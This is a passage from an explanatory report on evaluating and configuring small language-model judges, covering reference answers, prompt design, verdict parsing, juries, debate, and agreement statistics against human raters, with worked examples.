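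| Laddha and colleagues, general reasoning | Yes, as a bare option letter | The same 13 | 8 gain, 5 lose |
| Jayarao and colleagues | No | Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | +10 to +11 points on average |
| Subramanian | No | Qwen3.5-4B | +13 to +18 points on three benchmarks |
| Bi and colleagues | No | Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion | Between −4 and +6 points, no pattern |

Thinking increases a judge's running time much more than its computation. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking multiplied computation by only 1.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Time grows faster because a model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time. On Subramanian's laptop, the thinking judge took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.70 seconds for a decision model of the same size. At those speeds, 1,000 judgments made one after another would take about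 33 hours with the thinking judge and 12 minutes with the decision model.

### What a reference answer changes

Whether the judge had the correct answer may explain most of the table. The judges in Laddha and colleagues' test had it in the prompt and only needed to match it, so a long reply mainly gave them more chances to make mistakes. The other judges had to solve the problem before they could grade it, which takes reasoning. If this is right, giving a reference answer to a judge that can't reason should help it about as much as thinking helps a judge that can.

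Subramanian's results come close to a direct test. Kev-4B, an open decision model built on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, answers in a single pass. On JudgeBench it scored 66.6% without a reference answer and 88.0% with one. A related thinking model started from almost the same score and reached 84.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference from Kev-4B's 88.0%.

The reasoning moved to a larger model, GPT-5.6, which wrote the reference answers with its own reasoning switched on. Kev-4B's task also changed from picking the better of two responses to estimating, for each one, whether its final answer agreed with the reference.

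Subramanian tried this on all fourteen decision models. The results for six of them show where it works:

| Decision model | Parameters | JudgeBench, no reference | JudgeBench, with reference | RewardBench 2, no reference | RewardBench 2, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 66.6% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 68.5% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5 billion | 70.0% | 91.4% | 64.3% | 74.1% |
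| DReX v1.5 | 9 billion | 69.1% | 90.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Clef-flash | 9 billion | 68.0% | 82.0% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | Not published | 82.3% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| d1-ultra | Not published | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 79.1% |

On JudgeBench, where every question has a correct answer, the reference lets small judges score almost as well as large ones. Eleven of the fourteen decision models came within 3 points of the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored when it judged the pairs itself. Without a reference, only the strongest decision models matched even the non-reasoning GPT-5.6. Five of the fourteen, including Jev and d1-ultra, were statistically level with it on all five benchmarks that ask for the best response.

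On RewardBench 2, where many requests have no single correct answer, the reference lowered the scores of the two stronger models in the table. The small models still gained from it, but most did as well or better with a checklist of yes/no questions. On the items that test precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference, little better than guessing, and 50% with a checklist.

A reference saves the most money when many responses share a prompt. On JudgeBench pairs, judging with Kev-4B and references from GPT-5.6 costs $4.47 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $6.76 for having GPT-5.6 judge directly. That is a modest saving for a loss of about 5 points in accuracy. When Subramanian had judges pick the best of sixteen responses, one reference served all sixteen, and the cost per prompt was $0.0049 with Kev-4B as the judge and $0.0827 with GPT-5.6. On problems with a single answer, Kev-4B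 picked a correct response for 87.2% of prompts and GPT-5.6 for 91.2%.

Some results do not fit the matching explanation. Bi and colleagues gave their judges no reference, so reasoning should have helped, yet Qwen3's reasoning mode brought no consistent gain. Their standard prompt may be the cause, because it places the judgment "at the end of your evaluation", so the judges probably wrote out some reasoning whether the mode was on or off. Each set also had at most 300 answers, too few for a shift of 2 or 3 points to be strong evidence.

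On WinoGrande, by contrast, the judges had the correct letter, and Qwen3-4B still gained 23 points from reasoning. A judge that has the answer doesn't need to resolve the pronoun, so Laddha and colleagues' point that doing so takes several steps doesn't explain the gain. Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B scored about 94% on the same items with ten tokens, which is evidently enough to match a response to the correct letter, so the weakness seems to be specific to certain models.

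The form of the question probably matters too. Jayarao and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but still asked them which response was better. Qwen3-4B rose from 77.1% to 85.7% on the reasoning pairs, well below the 96.1% it reached by thinking, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model did not improve.

When an answer key is available, a good starting point for judges of about 4 billion parameters or more is to include the reference answer in the prompt and ask for only a short verdict. Without a key, a small judge should reason before giving its verdict if the extra time is acceptable. A tester can check both choices by running one judge on the same few hundred items with and without a reference, and with and without reasoning.

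### How much guidance a small judge can use

A longer prompt does not reliably make a better judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five prompts on 37 chat models. The judges graded 534 entries, most for harmful or unwanted content, and one person supplied the labels. The score was F1, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

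Models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the most elaborate prompts, especially one that led them through the judgment step by step. Most smaller models did as well or better with a basic prompt or a plain list of criteria, but Qwen2.5 14B was the exception. Biskupski and Kleber put the threshold at 14 billion parameters based on this one model, because they had dropped the other two of that size before the final round. A prompt that asked for the verdict before the explanation did slightly worse than the basic one, mainly with small models.

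Other results show that small judges can use guidance when it is split into narrow questions. Subramanian's checklist replaces one broad question with about ten narrow ones, such as whether the response follows every instruction. It raised Kev-4B's score on LLMBar from 71.8% to 81.1%, while the strongest decision models gained nothing on that benchmark. Answering narrow questions separately is probably easier for a small model than following a long set of instructions at once.

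Jayarao and colleagues found that the best kind of guidance depends on the task. On safety pairs, a written rubric raised Qwen3-4B from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it to 87.7%. Safety grading means applying a policy, which the rubric states. The 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with the rubric, although the paper describes this advantage as consistent across model sizes. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt gained about 4 points at each size but took roughly eight times the computation.

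The tone of the prompt can matter. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to grade like a supportive teacher, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12 points when the model had room to reason, because it began to reject right answers. Qwen3-14B, limited to ten tokens, changed by at most 0.2 points under any of six personas.

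A judge with special training may need the prompt format it learned. Biskupski and Kleber found that five specialized models had lower average scores than Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model given the basic prompt. Granite 3 Guardian, a safety filter, beat the chat model in four of the six categories of unwanted content, so it is a reasonable choice for that job. ShieldGemma, another filter, did about as well as guessing on criteria it had not learned. Prometheus 2, which was trained to accept custom criteria, beat the chat model only at spotting personal information. However, Biskupski and Kleber asked it for yes/no verdicts, while its training used a different format and relied on reference answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that it adapts poorly than that it grades poorly in its own format.

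### Turning the reply into a verdict

A judge that writes text needs a parser, and the parser needs a rule for replies it can't parse. The choice of rule can change the score by more than most differences between models.

Consider a pairwise judge that gives a readable verdict on 80% of items and is right on 60% of those:

| Rule for unreadable replies | Accuracy if the better response is first in half the pairs | Accuracy if it is always first |
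|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 60% |
| Count them as wrong | 48% | 48% |
| Treat them as "A" | 58% | 68% |

Under the last rule, a model that wrote only gibberish would score the same as a judge that always picks the first response.

The same rule can create a false improvement. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of its readable verdicts, but only 60% of its first replies are readable. If the rest are counted as "A", which is right half the time on a balanced set, measured accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If the judge formats every reply properly on a second turn, measured accuracy rises to 90%, although its judgment is no better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a debate experiment with this weakness. Its software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as "A". Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first and last rounds, but the software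 kept no raw replies, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

Leaving out unreadable replies is also risky, because they tend to cluster on difficult items. In Biskupski and Kleber's test, most of the final twelve models formatted about 99% of their replies correctly. But on attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, the step-by-step prompt lowered that share to 74–85% for open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some models refused to grade harmful text, and others answered "somewhat_similar", which was not an option.

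A study also needs to apply the same parsing rules to every judge. Biskupski and Kleber dropped models that failed to produce valid JSON, a structured text format, in at least 90% of replies, but they loosened the parser to keep Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left out closing brackets. Some of the small models they dropped might have stayed in the study with the same leniency.

Laddha and colleagues use a six-step parser. It looks for a verdict first in a special box, then in bold text, after a label such as "verdict:", in a one-word reply and in some common sentence patterns. If all of those fail, it takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" in the text, which could misread a reply such as "I see nothing incorrect here". They count a reply with no verdict as an error and publish the share of readable replies. That share was above 99.8% for the best judges, so parsing cannot explain the differences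 among them.

Running out of tokens raises the same problem. When Qwen3.5-4B reached its 4,000-token limit, Subramanian's software ended the reasoning and forced a verdict. This happened on 63% of the JudgeBench items, and the forced verdicts were nearly as accurate as the others (82.8% versus 86.0%). If the software had counted unfinished replies as wrong, the score would have been about 32% instead of 84%. On LLMBar, the forced verdicts were much less accurate than the others (70.9% versus 89.6%), so a larger budget might have helped there.

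Decision models return a probability for each option, so their output needs no parsing, but they can still fail to answer. On a benchmark of long documents, d1-ultra scored 45.9% when Subramanian counted rejected inputs as errors and 73.8% on the inputs it accepted. The first score estimates how it would perform on that workload, while the second measures how well it judges the inputs it accepts. A report needs both, along with the share of readable verdicts for each dataset and the rule for scoring unreadable ones. Saving the raw replies lets someone else apply a different rule.

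The output format also includes the scoring scale. Subramanian first had the text-writing judges score sixteen responses from 1 to 6, and on average between 10 and 15 tied for the top score. On this scale, Claude Opus 5.5, a large Anthropic model, picked a correct response for 67.3% of prompts. With a scale from 1 to 100, it reached about 91%. A coarse scale is a poor way to choose among many drafts, though it may be fine for pass/fail grading.

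### Juries and correlated errors

A jury combines several verdicts by majority vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Real judges tend to fail on the same items. *When the Judge Changes* models this with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability q that a juror gets an item right varies from item to item around the judge's average accuracy p. Errors are independent if q is the same for every item, but if q is close to 1 on some items and close to 0 on others, the jurors nearly always agree and voting changes the verdict on few items.

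The error correlation ρ sets how far q spreads. The model draws q from a beta distribution with parameters α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The accuracy of a jury of K members is the probability that more than half are right:

jury accuracy = sum over k > K/2 of C(K, k) × B(α + k, β + K − k) / B(α, β)

Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k jurors are right, and B is the beta function. For three jurors, the sum equals the average of 3q² − 2q³. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7:

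1. s = 1/0.7 − 1 = 0.4286, so α = 0.3 and β = 0.1286.
2. The average of q² is α(α + 1) / (s(s + 1)) = 0.6370.
3. The average of q³ is 0.6370 × (α + 2) / (s + 2) = 0.6033.
4. Jury accuracy is 3 × 0.6370 − 2 × 0.6033 = 0.704, or 70.4%.

Three times the cost buys 0.4 points. For three jurors, the algebra reduces to a short formula for the gain over a single judge:

gain = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

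| Error correlation | Accuracy of three judges at 70% each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

Most of the benefit is gone once the correlation reaches 0.3. Voting also makes results worse when p is below 50%, because if each judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often.

The measured correlations are at the bottom of this table. *When the Judge Changes* sampled the same judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar and found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the larger MiniMax judges. The formula predicted jury accuracy to within 2 points in every case, whereas predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points. This was an easier test than predicting a new jury, because the paper estimated ρ from the same votes. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote,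 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The formula predicts almost no change, and the rise is about eight items out of 419, so it is probably noise.

Laddha and colleagues found little benefit from mixing different models. They formed all ten possible juries of three from their five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, and seven of the ten did worse than Phi-4. Some of the shared errors may come from faulty labels in HellaSwag, and voting cannot fix those.

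A vote works better if the verdicts err for different reasons. Subramanian averaged Kev-4B's probabilities over both orders of the responses, which gained 5.5 points on JudgeBench and about 2 on three other benchmarks. A preference for one position pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions, so averaging largely cancels it. Adding two rewordings of the question raised the number of calls from two to six but brought no consistent benefit. For a pairwise judge, swapping the order is the natural use for a second call.

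### Debate between judges

In a debate, judges read one another's reasons and may change their verdicts before the final vote. Two studies of debate among small judges had opposite results.

Bi and colleagues gave three copies of a model different profiles, such as "logical thinker" and "robust reasoner". The copies criticized one another's evaluations, revised their own and voted. Laddha and colleagues also used three judges, which exchanged verdicts until they agreed, for at most five rounds. The figures below for Bi and colleagues are averages over three areas of competition mathematics.

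| Study | Model | Alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, no reference answer | Qwen3-14B | 69.1% | 87.4% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 62.4% | 85.1% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 70.8% | 83.6% |
| | Phi-4 | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| Laddha and colleagues, with reference answer | Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| | Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 86.9% |

Qwen3-4B gained 13 points in one study and lost almost 1 in the other, so the choice of model cannot explain the conflict. The most likely reason is that only one study supplied a reference answer. Without one, Qwen3-4B accepted many wrong answers, and another copy's objection could expose a mistake it had missed. When it had a reference answer, it was already right on most items, so discussion mostly put correct verdicts at risk. Laddha and colleagues found that when their Qwen3-4B copies disagreed at first, a copy with the correct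 verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases. Mixing strong and weak models led to a larger loss, more than 3 points relative to the strongest member.

The gains in the first study did not extend to Phi-4 or Gemma 3, so they still need an explanation. Extra reasoning alone does not explain them, since Qwen3's reasoning mode brought no such improvement on the same questions. Neither do the profiles alone, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rating when it judged by itself. The discussion itself may help Qwen3, but better-formatted replies in the later rounds could produce a similar pattern. Taking a plain vote among the three profiles and counting unreadable verdicts before and after the debate would separate these possibilities.

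Asking a judge to check its own work is a variant that takes less compute, but it mostly fails. Biskupski and Kleber had six models review their own first verdicts and correct any mistakes. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, most of all for the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

When a small judge scores well after working with a strong one, the high score may be due to the strong judge. In *When the Judge Changes*, Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% on LLMBar after debating with GLM-5.1, a much stronger model. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% with one call per item.

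## Measuring agreement with human raters

Once the judge's setup is fixed, a tester can compare its verdicts with human ratings. The choice of human raters can affect agreement more than the choice of judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had six sizes of Qwen2.5 score the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated every summary from 1 to 5 under the same instructions. The figures below are Pearson correlations, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

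| Rater | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| One person, against the rest of the same group | 0.761 | 0.622 |

The largest judge predicted the crowd's ratings at least as well as the experts' average score did, so the judges did not cause the low agreement with the crowd. A tester who had only the crowd's labels would not see this and would conclude that all six judges are useless.

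The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well, so they weren't clicking at random. But differences between the 16 summarization systems explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores, compared with about 27% for the experts. The crowd's scores depended more on the source article. Anyone who wants to rank summarizers therefore needs the experts' labels, and checking agreement among the raters would not have shown this.

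### Collecting the labels

The raters should resemble the people whose judgment matters in use, and a report should name the group. They should also be given the same task as the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had three people grade each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, which the judges also received. The raters had degrees, relevant expertise and experience with similar grading. They studied model examples, then had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks before the main grading began. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha. The pilot probably raised this figure by removing people who read the instructions differently from the project's organizers.

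Raters should work alone. The SummEval experts rated everything twice and could read one another's first scores before the second round. According to Narayanan, their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Raters also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. When a person's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to that person. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Showing them the reasoning before they voted would probably have raised the measured agreement without improving the judge.

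The number of raters per item limits the correlation that a judge can reach. If two single raters correlate at R, the average of k raters has a reliability of

reliability = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

and even a judge that tracked the raters' underlying opinion perfectly could expect a correlation of only the square root of that figure.

| Raters per item | Highest expected correlation if R = 0.5 | Highest expected correlation if R = 0.7 |
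|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Three raters provide most of the benefit of using several, and three is the smallest group that always produces a majority on a yes/no question. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of independent mistakes but doesn't remove a misunderstanding they share. SummEval's five crowdworkers shared one even though their average score had a reliability of 0.83.

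### When competent people disagree

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which hides the disagreement and makes the judge look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with individual raters and with the raters' majority label on the same texts. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average with the majority label.

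Some items that raters disagree on have no single right answer, so a vote can't find one. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and a careful rater may consider both ratings defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating forms require a single choice, so the label also reflects how the rater chooses between defensible ratings.

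A judge and a group of human raters can see a comment the same way and still give it opposite majority labels. Suppose that 35% of raters consider the comment clearly toxic, 35% consider it clearly harmless, and 30% would accept either verdict. If everyone in the last group picks "harmless", 35% of the raters' votes are for "toxic". If the judge has the same mix of opinions over repeated samples but picks "toxic" whenever it would accept either verdict, 65% of its votes are for "toxic".

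Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't tell from forced choices alone how many raters would have accepted both verdicts, unless the instructions say what to do in such cases. They tested how much this affects the choice of judge, using eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small seventh. When the comparison allowed for several acceptable verdicts, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, with nine models, reports 31% as the largest such loss.

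These losses depend on an assumption about how the original human raters resolved doubtful cases. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues could measure this for the models but not for the raters. They therefore tried a range of values for the raters, taken from the models' behavior. The losses were small when raters rarely found a second verdict acceptable and grew as this became more common. The experiment shows that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but how often this happens in practice is still unknown.

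The easiest fix is to write the missing rule, for example "if both readings are reasonable, choose 'maybe'". If no rule covers the cases, raters can tick every verdict they consider defensible, though this takes them more effort. The tester then compares, for each verdict, the share of raters who ticked it with the share of the judge's samples that included it. For labels that already exist, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both single verdicts and all defensible verdicts on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. If that is impossible, they recommend comparing the judge with the full distribution of raters' votes instead of the majority label.

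### Nine statistics on ten responses

Testers measure agreement with many statistics, and a judge can do well on some and badly on others. In the example below, a group of raters and a judge score ten invented responses from 0 to 100. A response counts as right if it scores 50 or more.

| Response | People's average score | Judge's score | People's verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
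| 1 | 90 | 95 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 80 | 85 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 75 | 90 | Right | Right |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | Right | Right |
| 5 | 60 | 75 | Right | Right |
| 6 | 55 | 45 | Right | Wrong |
| 7 | 40 | 70 | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | 30 | 60 | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | Wrong | Wrong |

The first five statistics below use the verdicts, and the other four use the scores.

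| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 7 matching verdicts out of 10 | 70% | How often does the judge give the people's verdict? |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) | 0.35 | How much better is that than chance? |
| Acceptance rate | 5 of the 6 right responses | 83% | How many good responses get through? |
| Detection rate | 2 of the 4 wrong responses | 50% | How many bad responses does the judge catch? |
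| Balanced accuracy | (83% + 50%) / 2 | 67% | How good is the judge if right and wrong count equally? |
| Pearson correlation | Shared variation in the two sets of scores | 0.89 | Do the scores rise together along a straight line? |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6 × 8 / (10 × 99) | 0.95 | Does the judge put the responses in the same order? |
| Mean absolute error | 150 points / 10 | 15 | How far is a typical score from the people's? |
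| Signed bias | (660 − 530) / 10 | +13 | Is the judge too generous or too harsh? |

The 0.54 in the kappa calculation is the agreement expected by chance. People call six of the ten responses right, and the judge calls seven right. Two raters giving verdicts at random at those rates would both say "right" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and both say "wrong" with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In Spearman's formula, which uses ranks, the 8 is the sum of the squared differences between the two rankings, and the 99 is 10² − 1. Pearson's correlation multiplies the two scores' differences from their averages for each response, adds up the products (5,295), and divides the total by the square root of 6,560 × 5,340, where 6,560 and 5,340 are the sums of the squared differences for each set of scores.

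This judge ranks the responses almost perfectly but passes half the bad ones, mostly because its scores are too high. Subtracting 13 points from every score would bring response 8 below the pass mark, raising agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.58. In a real test, the tester should estimate the correction on separate items. The judge would already be good for picking the best of several drafts, where only the order matters, but poor for filtering out bad answers.

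Kappa has a weakness of its own, since it changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. Take a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and catches 70% of wrong ones:

| Share of right answers | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 80% |

When one label becomes much more common than the other, percent agreement can rise and kappa can fall even though the judge hasn't changed. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found high percent agreement with low kappa on a category with this kind of imbalance. Readers couldn't have learned from either figure alone which label the models disagreed about, but they could have from acceptance and detection rates.

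*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) handles the same problem by sampling. Its judge labelled about 79% of facts in meeting summaries "supported", so the study gave its raters equal numbers of facts from each verdict. This design is sensible, but the tester has to reweight the facts to their natural proportions before calculating acceptance and detection rates.

Scales with several levels need a statistic that distinguishes near misses from large errors. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a five-level scale a miss of one level is penalized a sixteenth as much as a miss of four. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' combined five-level score on only 66.7% of items, but its weighted kappa was 0.84 because 98.5% of its scores were within one level. Weighted and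 unweighted kappas are not comparable, so a report has to state which one it uses.

### The human ceiling

A kappa of 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely people agree with one another on the same items. Testers call this level of agreement the human ceiling. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated it by leaving out one rater at a time, and compared it with the best judge in the study. The table also includes Han and colleagues' figures for the full Judge's Verdict set.

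| Items | Kappa, people with people | Kappa, judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, 894 pairs, best judge | 0.920 | 0.753 |
| Judge's Verdict, 200 technical answers, best judge | 0.562 | 0.620 |
| Judge's Verdict, all 1,994 answers, best of 54 judges | 0.801 | 0.813 |
| Judge's Verdict, all 1,994 answers, Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.801 | 0.774 |

On PandaLM, the best judge is clearly worse than a person at matching human raters. Excluding tied pairs probably removed many disputes and raised the human agreement figure. On the 200 technical answers, the best judge agrees with human raters more than they agree with each other.

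A judge can agree with a human rater more often than a second human rater does if it makes fewer random mistakes. Suppose half of a set of yes/no questions have the answer "yes", and each rater is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.36. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with a single rater on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the questions, for a kappa of 0.54. A perfect judge would reach 80% and a kappa of 0.60. "Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the level of agreement between two human raters, because a judge can exceed it.

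A judge can also pass an agreement test by sharing the raters' mistakes, such as a preference for confident wrong answers. Han and colleagues call judges above the human range "super-consistent" and accept that this may mean either better reliability or an oversimplified view of the task. A tester can't tell which from agreement figures, and has to read the items on which the judge and the raters differ or switch to labels based on known correct answers.

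Chance may explain the result on the technical answers. The difference is only 0.058, and with 200 items, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The judge was also the best of several, so luck is more likely to have raised its score. The human kappa varies with the sample, from 0.562 on the technical answers to 0.801 on the full set, so a tester can't use human agreement on someone else's items as the ceiling for a judge.

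The comparison also has to measure the judge and the human raters against the same standard. In the model above, each rater is right 80% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority on 73.8% of the questions, while individual raters agree with each other on 68%. The judge scores higher only because the majority vote is more accurate than a single rater. Comparing the judge with individual raters avoids this problem, and so does comparing both the judge and a left-out rater with the majority vote of the other raters.

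With a reference answer in the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo came within 0.03 of human agreement, which is encouraging for small judges. Han and colleagues class it as "human-like" because its kappa lies within one standard deviation of the average kappa between human raters. This label is less reliable than the kappa itself, because three raters form only three pairs, too few for a good estimate of a standard deviation. The published scores also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 received a deviation of almost exactly zero, so the average used in that calculation must have been about 0.78.

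Small validation studies often report that a judge agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and the raters and 0.76 among the raters. The kappa among raters comes from 90 comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.07. The result is equally compatible with a judge that matches the raters and one that is noticeably worse.

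### Why kappa looks so low on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues report that percent agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 33 to 41 points for every one of their 21 judges, and they attribute the gap to chance. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts (A, B and tie). Correcting for that gives

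(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.774

so chance accounts for only about 7 of the 34 points. If the judge almost never calls a tie, chance is closer to one half, and the corrected figure is 0.698. That still leaves about 19 points unexplained.

The likely explanation is in the paper's definitions. Its percent agreement excludes every pair that people called a tie, but its configuration table lists three labels for MT-Bench, including ties, and its discussion of kappa is based on all three. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement. Agreement would fall from 85% to about 67% if people called roughly a fifth of the pairs ties and the judge almost never did. Judges do avoid ties; in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions.

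Two other results support this reading. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same drop in 2023 without using kappa. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the simple correction with chance agreement set at one half turns Gemini's 95.6% agreement into 0.912, close to the reported 0.898. On JudgeBench the same calculation is off by up to 9 points, so something else must affect the figures there, perhaps ties called by the judge.

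Norman and colleagues are right that percent agreement makes a judge look more reliable than it is, and that kappa should be reported with it. But the 33-to-41-point difference comes mostly from leaving out ties, so a tester shouldn't subtract it from other people's agreement figures. Both statistics have to be calculated on the same items.

Those kappas also look better when compared with agreement between people. Zheng and colleagues report that people agreed with one another on 63% of MT-Bench votes in the first turn and 67% in the second, ties included. If chance agreement is one third, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. The 21 judges range from 0.376 to 0.511, so the best of them agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, and Qwen 3 8B is not far below, at 0.406. Noisy labels probably explain much of the crowding in the MT-Bench ranking, because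 they make it hard for a better judge to score much higher than the others.

### Two local judges against nine raters

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two judges of the kind people run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tuned to follow instructions, answered 100 questions once each at a low, medium and high temperature. The questions covered facts, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 responses from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every response three times using a written rubric, and Tiwari compared each judge's average score with the average human score.

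| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Spearman correlation | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Signed bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

The last row shows a form of test-retest reliability. The judge that gave the same answer more often when rerun agreed less with the human raters. The two judges correlated at 0.531 with each other, more than either did with the raters, so using a second small judge to check the first would have overstated how well the first agreed with people. Length explains little of the disagreement, since controlling for it changed each correlation by less than 0.03.

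The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Category (60 responses each) | Correlation, Llama 3 8B | Correlation, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

With 60 responses, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.25. Qwen's lead in mathematics is probably real, but the differences in reasoning and writing are too small to distinguish from chance. The true margins are probably wider, because the 60 responses cover only 20 questions and Tiwari calculated the intervals as if the three responses to each question were independent.

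A correlation depends on how much the responses differ in quality, and GPT-2 at this size writes mostly poor ones. If all the responses lie between bad and mediocre, a judge's ordinary errors can swamp the differences between them. The standard correction for a narrow range is

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where u is the number of times wider the spread of human scores would be in a more varied set. It assumes that the judge's scores follow the same straight line, with errors of the same size, over the wider range.

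| Spread of human scores | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 2 times as wide | 0.50 | 0.59 |
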